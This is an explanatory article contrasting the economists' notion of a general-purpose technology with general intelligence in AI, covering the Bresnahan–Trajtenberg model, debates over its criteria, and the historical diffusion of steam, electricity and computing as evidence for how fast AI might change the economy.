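# General-Purpose Technology in Economics and General Intelligence in AI

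## What are the two meanings of "general", and what argument depends on them?

In economics, a general-purpose technology is one that most industries use as an input, that keeps improving, and that makes further invention by its users more worthwhile. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence is the ability to solve problems across many kinds of tasks, including ones the solver had no preparation for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task a human can, although some authors require less.

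The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea of a general-purpose technology in 1995. Many economists now class AI with steam and electricity, and expect its effects to take decades because the effects of those technologies did. Whether that follows depends partly on which kind of generality AI has.

### Breadth of use and breadth of ability

An electric motor has thousands of uses because so many machines, such as pumps, lifts, lathes and sewing machines, need a turning shaft, but somebody has to design each machine around the motor. A capable new employee has a different kind of breadth, because the employee does most of the thinking needed to adapt to each task. A manager can say that too many deliveries arrive late and leave the employee to find the records, talk to the drivers and work out the rest.

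Either property can exist without the other. Nearly every industry uses electricity, but electricity does not solve problems by itself. A machine with general intelligence that was kept in a laboratory would not be a general-purpose technology, because no industry would be using it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, quotes a definition from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition does not include industries, users or follow-on inventions.

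People still confuse the two meanings. For about two years, they shared screenshots of chatbots miscounting the letter r in "strawberry" as proof that the machines were not really intelligent. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, an essay from July 2026, attributes this to a confusion of meanings. The miscounting was evidence about the general ability of a language model (a program that learns to predict text), but it had little bearing on how many industries could use a system that drafts, translates and writes code. Developers later worked around the weakness by having the surrounding software send counting tasks to ordinary code, which made the whole system more useful without making the model better at counting.

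The European Union's AI Act adds a third usage. It regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition fits the economists' sense only loosely, although *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* equates the two. The Act's definition depends on what a model can do, so a model could meet it on the day of its release with no users. A general-purpose technology in the economists' sense needs users in most industries and inventions that build on it.

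The abbreviation GPT adds to the confusion. Economists have long used it for "general-purpose technology", but in ChatGPT, and in the names of the OpenAI models behind it, it stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", a kind of language model. The Economist's *The AI boom* (2023) joked that the letters might as well stand for the economists' term, and *AI and the Economy* (2026) warns readers not to confuse the two. The overlap is a coincidence. A generative pre-trained transformer may have no economic importance, and a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, need not involve a language model.

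### The gradual-diffusion argument

Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through firms, households and countries. The argument that AI's effects will be gradual has three steps:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. Past general-purpose technologies took decades to change the economy.
3. So AI will probably take decades to change the economy.

The claim about AI has respectable support. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI appears to have all the features economists look for in a general-purpose technology, and judge that most of the labour-market transition probably still lies ahead. The Economist supports the claim about history with the example of James Watt, who patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam did not overtake water as a source of industrial power in Britain until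 the 1830s. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, written for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) combines the two claims, arguing that AI is probably a general-purpose technology and that such technologies have their full effects only after the economy has reorganised around them.

Whether AI is a general-purpose technology depends only on how widely people use it and what they go on to invent with it. Someone can therefore accept that AI is one while believing that no machine will ever match a human mind. The claim about the history of such technologies concerns engines, motors and computers, none of which had general intelligence.

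The argument that AI will take decades because earlier technologies did assumes that AI resembles them in whatever made them slow. General intelligence could weaken that assumption. If factories were slow to benefit from motors because people had to redesign the factories, a machine that could do the redesigning might shorten the delay. It might not if most of the delay came from the time it takes to build things or change laws. The Economist states the gradual view but allows for this exception, saying that a technology able to do almost any task a typical person can do would take humanity into "uncharted economic territory".

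Even in the historical record, the delay of "decades" varies. Kishtainy notes that information technology raised productivity faster than steam had, and that AI may have its effect sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did. This departs less from the argument than general intelligence would, since it requires only a trend towards shorter delays.

### Reference classes and base rates

The gradual-diffusion argument is a forecast based on similar cases. Forecasters call these cases a reference class, and they call the frequency or speed of an event among them its base rate.

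In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains the method through his own mistake. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year they had an outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said about 40 percent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Fox knew this history, but a few minutes earlier he had also guessed about two years, without connecting it to his own project. The team finished the book eight years later, and the ministry never used it.

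Fox's other teams were the reference class, and the 40 percent failure rate and the seven to ten years were the base rates. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the eight-year result a fluke. He recommends the method because it gives the forecaster a starting point to adjust for the particulars of the case, provided the forecaster has chosen the class properly.

That condition is hard to meet for AI. Fox's class fit well because the other teams were doing nearly the same job, but AI belongs to several classes at once. It is a general-purpose technology, and it is also software, which a company can deliver over the internet to the whole world in a day. A machine with general intelligence might count as an addition to the workforce as much as an addition to the stock of equipment. These classes have different base rates, and we can't tell from the historical record which one to use. The class of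 general-purpose technologies is also small, and its members, such as steam, electricity and computing, differ a good deal.

The length of the wait also depends on which events are timed, a choice that gets less attention. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) divides the history of each technology into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For computing, these are the microprocessor in 1971, the first popular personal computers in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981, a span of ten years. The Economist, also for computing, counts from the first silicon integrated circuits to the American productivity boom of the mid-1990s, a wait of more than three decades.

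By the shorter timescale, from breakthrough to mass standard, AI has already arrived. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* dates the breakthrough to AlexNet, an image-recognition program of 2012, and the mass standard to ChatGPT in November 2022. So the argument that AI will take decades must be about something later than the appearance of a popular product, such as a measurable rise in output across the economy. A forecast that doesn't specify this later event is not very informative.

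### Invention, products, adoption and diffusion

Several things have to happen between a discovery and a change in the economy. Invention creates a new method or capability. Product development turns it into something people can use. Adoption is a particular person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the spread of adoption across the economy, along with the accompanying changes in working practice.

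The online law journal Jotwell gives an example from legal work. Creating the next version of a large language model is invention. Building a better legal research tool on top of it is product development, which many writers call innovation. Persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Adoption falls in between, as when one lawyer starts checking citations with the tool while the rest of the firm works as before.

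In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation. In early adoption, for example, individuals make simple apps with an AI code editor. In adaptation, habits and institutions change to suit the technology. His example is software so cheap to make that people can have it tailored to themselves. He classes the code editor as a product and the language model inside it as the invention.

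Software companies have made one of these steps nearly instantaneous, since they can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of chatbot users overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, distinguish this step, deployment, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use the capability, for how long and for what. Their example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Usage then rose sharply when OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The low figure therefore reflected the product's design as well as its users' habits. Changing that design raised usage quickly, but reorganising a hospital or a law firm is slower.

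Much disagreement about AI timelines comes from people timing different stages. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate the date when a capability first exists, the date when it is built into widely used products, and the date when it begins to affect productivity or jobs on a large scale. One person may predict AGI by 2030 and another may predict no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may turn out to be right. (AGI here means systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is a lower bar than every human task.)

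In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation needs economic deployment as well as capability. They also warn that rewording a question can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, so part of the 69-year gap may come from wording rather than from a delay that researchers expect.

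### Gradual capability and gradual adoption

Like "general", "gradual" is ambiguous. It can describe how smoothly the abilities of AI systems improve, or how quickly people adopt them. AI researchers discuss the smoothness of improvement under the name "takeoff", which usually means the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level.

AI's capability and its effect on the economy can change separately. Sarma and colleagues describe a case in which capability jumps inside a laboratory while the economy barely changes, and outsiders have little way of knowing about the jump. They also describe the reverse, in which each new model is only modestly better than the last, but firms adopt it at once and the economy changes a great deal.

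The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, hold the first combination. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening but will reach economic growth only with "long and variable lags". They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and suggest 4 or 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which is more than double the current rate.

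Evidence about how quickly AI spreads is therefore not evidence about how quickly its capabilities improve, or vice versa. A survey showing that few firms have reorganised around AI does not show whether the next model will be slightly or vastly better, and a steep climb in test scores does not show how quickly firms will reorganise. Some readers confused the two in 2025, when disappointment with GPT-5 seemed to win converts to the view that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that view, did not accept the disappointment as support for it, because they had argued that the effects will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Their argument therefore does not depend on whether a new model is disappointing or impressive.

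Readers can miss the difference in discussions of takeoff, because some writers define takeoff by capability and others by output. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if AI takes decades or centuries to go from human-level to superhuman. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if the economy doubles in four years before it ever doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 4.7 percent, near the middle of the range Moll and Imas consider reasonable, doubling takes fifteen years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is thus far faster than anything the gradual-diffusion argument predicts, so two people who both say they expect slow change may expect very different rates of growth.

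Capability and diffusion may still be causally linked. A sufficiently capable system might help its users overcome the obstacles that delay its adoption, in which case a jump in capability would also speed up diffusion. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how tightly the two processes are linked. Anyone who infers fast diffusion from fast progress needs to explain which obstacles the new capability removes. Inferring slow diffusion from the history of steam and electricity likewise requires explaining why those obstacles would remain.

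## What makes a technology general-purpose in economics?

By the early 1990s, economists had known for more than thirty years that better technology was the main source of long-run growth, but their models contained almost nothing about technology itself. They measured its contribution as a residual, the growth in output left over after accounting for labour, machinery and other inputs. In such a model, the microprocessor looks no different from any other new electronic gadget. Economic historians, by contrast, had written at length about the special importance of the steam engine, electricity and the semiconductor chip.

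In *General Purpose Technologies*, the working paper that became their 1995 article, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) asked whether something in the engineering of the steam engine or the silicon chip could explain why it mattered to a whole economy. Their theory traces the effect to the relationship between the industry that supplies such a technology and the many industries that buy it.

### The generic function

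They picture the technologies of any period as a tree, which in its simplest form has two levels. A handful of basic technologies, perhaps only one, are at the top. The industries that use them, called application sectors, are below and may have nothing in common except that they buy the same input.

A general-purpose technology has three characteristics: it is widely used, it improves steadily, and it tends to make its users' own inventing more worthwhile. It is widely used because it performs a generic function, a basic operation that a large share of products and production systems need or could use. The third characteristic, called innovational complementarity, works in both directions, since advances by users also make it more profitable to improve the technology.

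The generic function of the steam engine, and later the electric motor, was continuous rotary motion. Its range of uses was not obvious in advance because sewing, polishing and cutting were done by hand, and little about them suggested that a turning shaft could do the work. Mechanising these jobs was often unprofitable until engines and motors became much cheaper relative to the power they delivered.

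The generic function of semiconductors is binary logic, the processing of signals that take one of two values. An engineer can break down almost any machine's operation into steps that turn an input into an output, and a circuit of two-valued components can perform most of those steps. When the integrated circuit appeared, accountants were already doing something like computing, but few people would have described the mixing of fuel and air in a car engine in those terms.

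Binary logic is often a clumsy substitute for the mechanism it replaces. A mechanical clock slows down a fast movement with gears, which can have any size and number of teeth. A digital clock uses a chain of identical components called flip-flops, each of which halves the speed. This takes more steps, but the same flip-flop also works in a computer, so manufacturers could produce it in enormous volumes and learn to make it cheaply. Partly for this reason, the price of a kilobit of computer memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than one cent by the early 1990s. The broad market helped the technology improve, and those improvements broadened the market further.

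The electric motor is Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's main example of innovational complementarity. Motors cut factories' energy costs, but much of the benefit came from changes owners made to their factories. A steam engine drove machines through belts and shafts, so owners had to group machines by their power needs and keep them close to the engine. Small electric motors let owners put each machine wherever the flow of work required. As motors became better and cheaper, owners stood to gain more from redesigning their factories.

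### The model of supplier and user

The paper's basic model covers a single period. One supplier makes the general-purpose technology and chooses its quality, z. Each application sector chooses the level of its own technology, T. In personal computing, z would include the number of transistors on a microprocessor and its clock speed, while T would be the performance of the finished computer. The user pays a price w for each unit of the input and spends C(T) on research and development to reach level T. It chooses T to maximise

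π(w, z, T) − C(T)

where π is the user's payoff before research costs. The payoff rises with the quality of the input and falls with its price.

Innovational complementarity is the assumption that, for any sector that buys the technology,

∂²π/∂z∂T > 0

Innovational complementarity means that an extra unit of the user's own technology is worth more when the supplier's technology is better. This is a stronger condition than benefiting from a better input. A more efficient motor lowers a bakery's electricity bill even if the bakery never changes how it works. To meet the condition, the motor must also make such changes more valuable to the bakery.

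The user raises T until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in. A higher z makes each unit of T bring in more, so the user raises T further. The supplier earns a margin of w − c on each unit it sells, where c is the unit production cost. A rise in T makes users' demand more responsive to quality, which in turn gives the supplier a reason to raise z. Higher quality also draws in application sectors where the technology was previously unprofitable.

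This two-way response is why a few technologies could matter so much to growth, but it also works in reverse. If the supplier spends less on quality, users have less reason to innovate. Some stop using the technology, and the smaller market gives the supplier a reason to cut spending again.

### Why markets give "too little, too late"

When the supplier and the users deal only at arm's length, they trade at a price and make no agreements about each other's research. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg prove that both sides then innovate less than would be best for society, and that fewer sectors may adopt the technology. Each side pays for all of its own research but receives only part of the benefit.

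A small example, not taken from their paper, shows the problem. A supplier and a user can each invest 4. They evenly split a return of 9 if both invest, 2 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. The table gives each side's gain after costs.

| | User invests | User holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier invests | Supplier 0.5, user 0.5 | Supplier −3, user 1 |
| Supplier holds back | Supplier 1, user −3 | Supplier 0, user 0 |

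If both invest, they gain a total of 1. But if the supplier invests, the user gets 1 by holding back and only 0.5 by investing. If the supplier holds back, the user loses 3 by investing and nothing by holding back. The user therefore does better by holding back in either case, and so does the supplier. As a result, neither invests, and they miss out on a project that would have paid for itself.

Splitting the return differently would not get both sides to invest in the project. Once one side has invested, the other's investment costs 4 and raises the joint return by 7, so it is worthwhile only if the investor gets at least four-sevenths of the return. Both sides can't get that much, because it is more than half.

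The same conflict appears in the full model, where each side can vary its spending, but there it usually reduces innovation rather than preventing it. If the supplier charges only its production cost, users have the right incentive to innovate, but the supplier earns nothing from its research. The supplier would have the right incentive if it could charge every user the full value of the technology, but users would then gain nothing from their own innovations. No ordinary price gives both sides the full return on their inventions, so monopoly is not the root of the problem. The proof assumes that the supplier's share of the total benefit does not grow as quality improves, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg consider more plausible than the opposite but do not establish.

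In economics, an externality is an effect on other people that a decision-maker has no reason to count. The externality between supplier and user is vertical, because it runs up and down the tree. Users also create a horizontal externality for one another. When carmakers buy more chips or find more demanding uses for them, the chip maker has more reason to improve its product, and the makers of medical scanners get better chips too. The carmakers have no reason to count that benefit when they decide how much to spend on research.

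A large and demanding customer can partly make up for this. Many writers credit the US Defense Department with building much of the American microelectronics industry in the 1950s and 1960s. The department was willing to pay for components well beyond what anyone could then make, and took on some of the risk by guaranteeing purchases. The Bell telephone system and IBM had a similar effect as private customers, as did the nineteenth-century railways, whose need for steel rails led to better materials for everyone.

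The horizontal externality is stronger when an improvement made for one industry is useful in others. Steam engines met this condition only partly. Nuvolari, in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, notes that after high-pressure engines appeared in the early nineteenth century, engineers in mining, manufacturing and shipping improved them largely separately, each group using its own rules of thumb. Some improvements that worked in one industry failed in others. To that extent, a mine owner's demand for better engines did little for shipowners, and "the steam engine" was less of a single technology than the model requires.

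### Agreements and foresight

A binding contract could solve the problem in the two-party example, since each side would gain 0.5 by promising to invest if the other did. In practice, such contracts are hard to enforce, and the parties often can't specify in advance what they want each other to invent. Contracts also have their own horizontal externality, because each application sector would prefer that another sector do the work of arranging one. For a long time, IBM and AT&T were big enough to coordinate much of the development in computing and telephones. As competition increased, firms turned to alliances, industry consortia and formal standards, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg think probably fell well short of a full solution.

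They extend the model to many periods, with the supplier and the users taking turns to introduce a new generation of technology. The better each side can foresee what the other will do, the further both eventually advance. With no foresight, both sides end up at the same low level as in the one-period model. Poor foresight also makes each step smaller, which delays innovation as well as reducing it.

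The personal computer industry shows what foresight involves. Computer makers in the early 1990s knew roughly when Intel's next microprocessor would arrive and how fast it would be. They could begin designing machines around it but could not finish until they had the chip to test. Intel made other computer parts, even though they earned no profit, to learn what its next microprocessor should include.

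At first, such mutual knowledge may be missing entirely. *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (Bresnahan, 2012) considers inventors in separate industries who don't know what the others could make. Each inventor multiplies the gain from a matching invention by the chance of finding one, so an inventor who puts that chance at one in five counts only a fifth of the gain and may decide not to start. Talking to the other industry may not help much, because neither side has anything to show. Often somebody has to build and sell an imperfect product first, so that potential users can see what is possible and suppliers can see what users want.

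The theory explains how a technology could drive growth in many industries, but it does not measure how much growth any technology caused. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg model one supplier and its customers, not a whole economy, and infer the effect on national growth from that model. They propose an equation for testing the theory with data on research spending and productivity, but leave the estimation to later work.

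### From three characteristics to six

Later economists applied the idea to many more technologies and disagreed about what qualified. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reviewed the resulting literature and proposed six identifying characteristics:

1. The technology develops together with a cluster of others that define and support it. Engineers use computers to design chips, which then go into better computers.
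2. It enables many inventions outside that cluster that would otherwise have been impossible or uneconomic. Electricity helped make the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible.
3. Its effects typically extend to technologies that transform economic, social or political life, as social media have changed political communication.
4. It has no close substitutes in many or most of its applications. Nothing else could power a computer or a television.
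5. It has a wide array of applications. It may have many uses, like electricity, or a single use that industries across the economy need, like the railway.
6. It starts out crude, often with few uses, and becomes more complex. The electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but no single date marks the change.

Most of this develops the original three characteristics. The absence of close substitutes is a new characteristic, and the generic function is no longer included. Bekar and colleagues accept that general-purpose technologies often perform a generic function, but they dropped it because many ordinary technologies do too, and because they wanted to avoid fruitless arguments about what the function is in each case. Historians had already argued about the function of steam engines. Early steam engines produced back-and-forth motion,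 and engineers had known for centuries how to convert between that and rotary motion. The engine's more important contribution may have been power that did not depend on location. The generic function can still help explain why a technology spread across so many industries, but it is a poor test of whether a technology is general-purpose.

With the single-use technologies in the fifth item, the class is much wider and includes the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship, which had a few related uses but changed trade, finance and shipbuilding across Europe. Bekar and colleagues prefer the wider class because they want to study how several general-purpose technologies interact, and a strict definition leaves at most one in each era.

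They are stricter about keeping economic effects out of the definition. Other economists had reserved the term for technologies important enough to have a "protracted aggregate impact". Under that definition, economists can't ask whether technologies with these technical features always have such an impact, because those that don't are excluded. Older growth models had a similar fault. They defined technology so that any change in it had to affect productivity at once, which made them useless for studying why the spread of computers at first did not affect productivity.

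Their example is the laser, which meets the six criteria because astronomers, shops and hospitals all use it and many later inventions would have been impossible without it. Lasers caused no great disruption, however, because they fitted into the existing economy. Calling something a general-purpose technology under this definition therefore does not establish how large its economic effects are.

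### The cotton gin and the felt-tipped pen

In 2011, the economic historian Alexander Field doubted that the class of general-purpose technologies was useful at all. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from its seeds, had a single purpose but arguably very large effects on productivity. The felt-tipped pen has many purposes but was only a slight improvement on what people already had. If generality and importance are only weakly related, a historian looking for important inventions has little reason to sort them by generality.

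Bekar and colleagues reply that the theory allows technologies outside the class to have large effects. This is how they answer the case of the cotton gin, but they also concede that the class is not a list of history's most important inventions. They exclude the pen because it has many close substitutes.

That exclusion rests on the most disputed of the six characteristics. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, argue that almost every general-purpose technology has substitutes, even if they are not equally good. In the 1930s, for example, gas and electricity companies competed hard for household customers. Bekar and colleagues could answer that gas was never a substitute for electricity in running a radio, but that answer makes the criterion a matter of degree. Innovational complementarity gives a stronger reason to exclude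 the pen. An improved felt-tipped pen does not lead hospitals or carmakers to redesign their work, whereas an improved motor or chip may.

Field also objected that the criteria are hard to apply, and the growing number of candidates supports his objection. Nuvolari notes that writers have added the water wheel, the internal combustion engine, the factory system, mass production and even chemical engineering to the original list. Bekar and colleagues respond that technologies lie on a continuum from very specific to very general, and that economists often divide a continuum for convenience. For example, economists distinguish monopolies from competitive industries, although no exact number of firms separates one kind of market from the next. This reasonably defends having borderline cases, but the class still needs a clear way to exclude technologies.

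Data have not supplied a clear test for general-purpose technologies. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent citations to test whether electricity was one, and found that later patents citing electrical inventions covered a narrower range of fields than those citing chemical ones. Bekar and colleagues object that the inventor of a radio or a computer does not need to cite electricity, and that many of the changes involved in redesigning factories were never patented. They are surely right that a test is bad if it rules out electricity. But they also hold that failing to find the six characteristics in a technology does not prove it lacks them, unless the technology has so few uses that someone could check them all. That standard makes it much easier to classify a technology as general-purpose than to rule it out.

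### Who does the inventing

Neither definition includes a technology that people simply buy and switch on. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, an application sector must be an actual or potential user of the technology, must earn more as the technology improves, and must be able to profit from its own research and development. Banks, for example, were among the earliest users of mainframe computers, and they mostly developed their own software for processing transactions and changed their procedures to suit it.

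Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, called this activity co-invention to distinguish it from the original invention. They warned that it can be complex and uncertain, and can become a bottleneck. For example, a supplier can double the speed of a chip without helping a hospital work out how to use it.

Some users find co-invention much harder than others. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe a study of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Those in large cities, where expertise was easier to find, were more likely to have adopted advanced internet systems for managing operations and customers, but slightly less likely to use email and web browsing, which took little skill to set up. Another study found that hospitals with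 many health-technology workers nearby eventually cut their costs by adopting electronic records. Hospitals without such workers still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption.

The theory thus assumes that someone in each application sector does the inventing, and that the sector pays for it. In the model this expense is C(T), which depends only on how far the sector wants to advance. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg mention in a footnote that it might also depend on z, the quality of the general-purpose technology, but they leave this out because it would not change their analysis. The omission hardly matters for motors, since a better motor makes a new factory layout more valuable but does not help anyone design it. Computers do help with design, and a machine that could do the redesigning itself would reduce C(T) much further.

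## How long did steam, electricity and computing take to spread, and why?

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and steam made its largest contribution to British productivity about eighty years later. In the United States, about forty years passed between the first commercial power stations and the factory productivity boom of the 1920s. Computing took about twenty-five years, from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the late 1990s. Each of these periods is a diffusion lag, the time between a technology's first practical use and its widespread use or measurable effect on output.

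The three round numbers are less comparable than they look, because each depends on the starting date chosen. The lags also had different causes. Electricity spread slowly largely because factory owners had to reorganise their factories around it, whereas steam spread slowly mostly because it was too expensive for decades.

### Steam

Britain already had steam engines in 1769. They were of an older design, by Thomas Newcomen, and worked mainly in mines. Watt's engine burned less than half as much coal for the same work, but water wheels remained the country's main source of mechanical power for another sixty years. The economic historian Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, relies on these estimates of the horsepower in use:

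| Year | Steam | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 |

Steam caught up with water as a source of power in Britain in 1830, when steam made up only about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock. Steam power grew thirteenfold over the next forty years but stayed concentrated in a few industries. In 1870, mines and cotton mills had almost half of it, while farms and most services outside transport hardly used it.

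Early steam engines were expensive to run. A Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and Watt's burned 12.5. (Crafts gives these figures per horsepower per year, which must be a slip, since 30 pounds of coal would not last an engine that long.) High-pressure engines cut coal use to 5 pounds per horsepower-hour by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth.

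Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure steam engines in Cornwall early in the nineteenth century. They were profitable there because coal was expensive and the tin mines needed a lot of power. In Lancashire's textile mills, where coal was cheap, they were not profitable until engineers developed a better boiler in the early 1840s. A horsepower of steam cost a typical mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 by 1870. A mill owner with a good river site therefore had little reason to switch to steam before the 1840s. In the United States, steam became the cheaper source of power in most places only in the 1850s, and it overtook water in the 1860s.

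### Measuring the contribution to growth

Counting engines does not show how much they added to national output. For that, economists use growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among its sources:

growth of output = (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers, and total factor productivity growth is the residual.

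To estimate how much one technology adds to growth in output per worker, economists treat its equipment as a separate kind of capital. They multiply the equipment's share of national income by the growth in equipment per worker, then add the gain from improvements in the technology itself, which they can estimate from the fall in its real cost.

Between 1850 and 1870, income from stationary steam engines made up about 1.2 percent of British national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of 0.06 percentage points a year. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06 points and railways added 0.26, for a total of 0.38.

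The early effect was so small because income from steam engines was only a thousandth of national income. Steam horsepower per worker grew almost as fast between 1760 and 1800, at 4.3 percent a year, but that growth contributed only about 0.004 percentage points a year.

*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) applied the method to American electricity. The table combines those results with Crafts's 2003 figures for steam and computing. "Computing" here includes software and telecommunications equipment.

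| Technology and country | Period | Contribution to growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–29 alone | 0.98 |
| Computing, United States | 1974–90 | 0.68 |
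| Computing, United States | 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| Computing, United States | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

At its peak, steam contributed little more than half of what computing contributed in 1974–90, a period when economists complained that they could not see any effect from computers. Part of the gap arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which nobody has done for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to the computing figure, so steam would still be well behind without it.

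The comparison with electricity is less reliable because only the electricity figures include an estimate of spillovers, which are gains to users beyond the ordinary return on their equipment, such as those from rearranging a factory. The figures for steam and computing leave spillovers out because nobody had measured them convincingly. Without spillovers, electricity's contribution in the 1920s falls from 0.98 points to about 0.3.

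The breakdown also shows that steam's eighty-year lag combines a fairly quick technology, railways, with a very slow one, stationary engines. Railways made up about two-thirds of steam's peak contribution. The first major line opened in 1830, the main routes were in place by the early 1850s, and by 1855 the railways' capital stock equalled 30 percent of a year's national output. Their contribution peaked within forty years of the first line. Stationary engines contributed most in 1870–1910, more than a century after Watt's patent.

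Better data published since then still show a slow start. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) finds that British output per worker grew by a little under 0.4 percent a year in the sixty years after 1770. He also places the start of the steam age after 1830.

### Electricity

Electric motors supplied less than 1 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1889, according to figures that *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) compiled from earlier studies. The share rose to 5 percent in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Motors took about forty years to become the normal source of power, and for much of that time factories used them in a way that brought little benefit.

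Steam-powered factories drove their belts with line shafts, long metal bars that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the factory stopped.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the switch from steam to electricity in factories through the engineering journals of the time. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now use electricity from a dam some distance upriver, but the work on the factory floor did not change.

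During the 1890s some owners began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 departments. Group drive let a department run late without turning shafts all over the plant. It also let architects put workshops in separate wings, which would have been hard to reach with belts.

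The last step was unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor and the shafts were no longer needed. Owners could arrange their machines by the flow of work, the space overhead was free for travelling cranes and skylights, and a breakdown stopped only one machine.

Owners had first bought motors to save coal, but fuel or purchased electricity usually made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product. The larger gain was in output. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, reported that factories often produced 20 or 30 percent more after adopting electric drive, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. He was summarising manufacturers' own estimates, which had no comparison group, and satisfied firms were probably more likely to speak up at engineering meetings.

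Industry-wide data give better evidence. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.5 percent a year between 1899 and 1919, and by 5.3 percent a year in the following decade, when unit drive became common. Productivity accelerated most in the industries that took up unit drive most, and Crafts cites an estimate, based on this pattern, that unit drive accounted for 2.4 of the 5.3 percentage points. The estimate may overstate the effect of unit drive, because large firms run by salaried managers were also spreading at the time, and an industry that was modernising its management may well have been buying motors too.

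### Computing

Choosing a starting date is harder for computing, because large computers were in use by 1952, two decades before the microprocessor. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) dates the start of both electricity and computing to the year the technology reached 1 percent of the relevant total in the median industry, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computing.

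By this rule, electrification took about 35 years and levelled off around 1929. Computing was still spreading when their data ended in the early 2000s, and its growth had started to slow only around 1997. They conclude that computing was spreading more slowly than electricity had. However, they measure electricity by its share of factory horsepower and computing by the share of computers and software in the capital stock. Electricity's share could approach 100 percent because nearly all factory machines need power, but computing's share could not, since a country also needs buildings and vehicles.

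Manufacturing industries adopted electricity at about the same time, but computing spread much less evenly across industries. By 1975, computers and software made up more than 5 percent of the capital stock in the leading six of 62 industries, while some industries did not adopt them substantially until after 1985.

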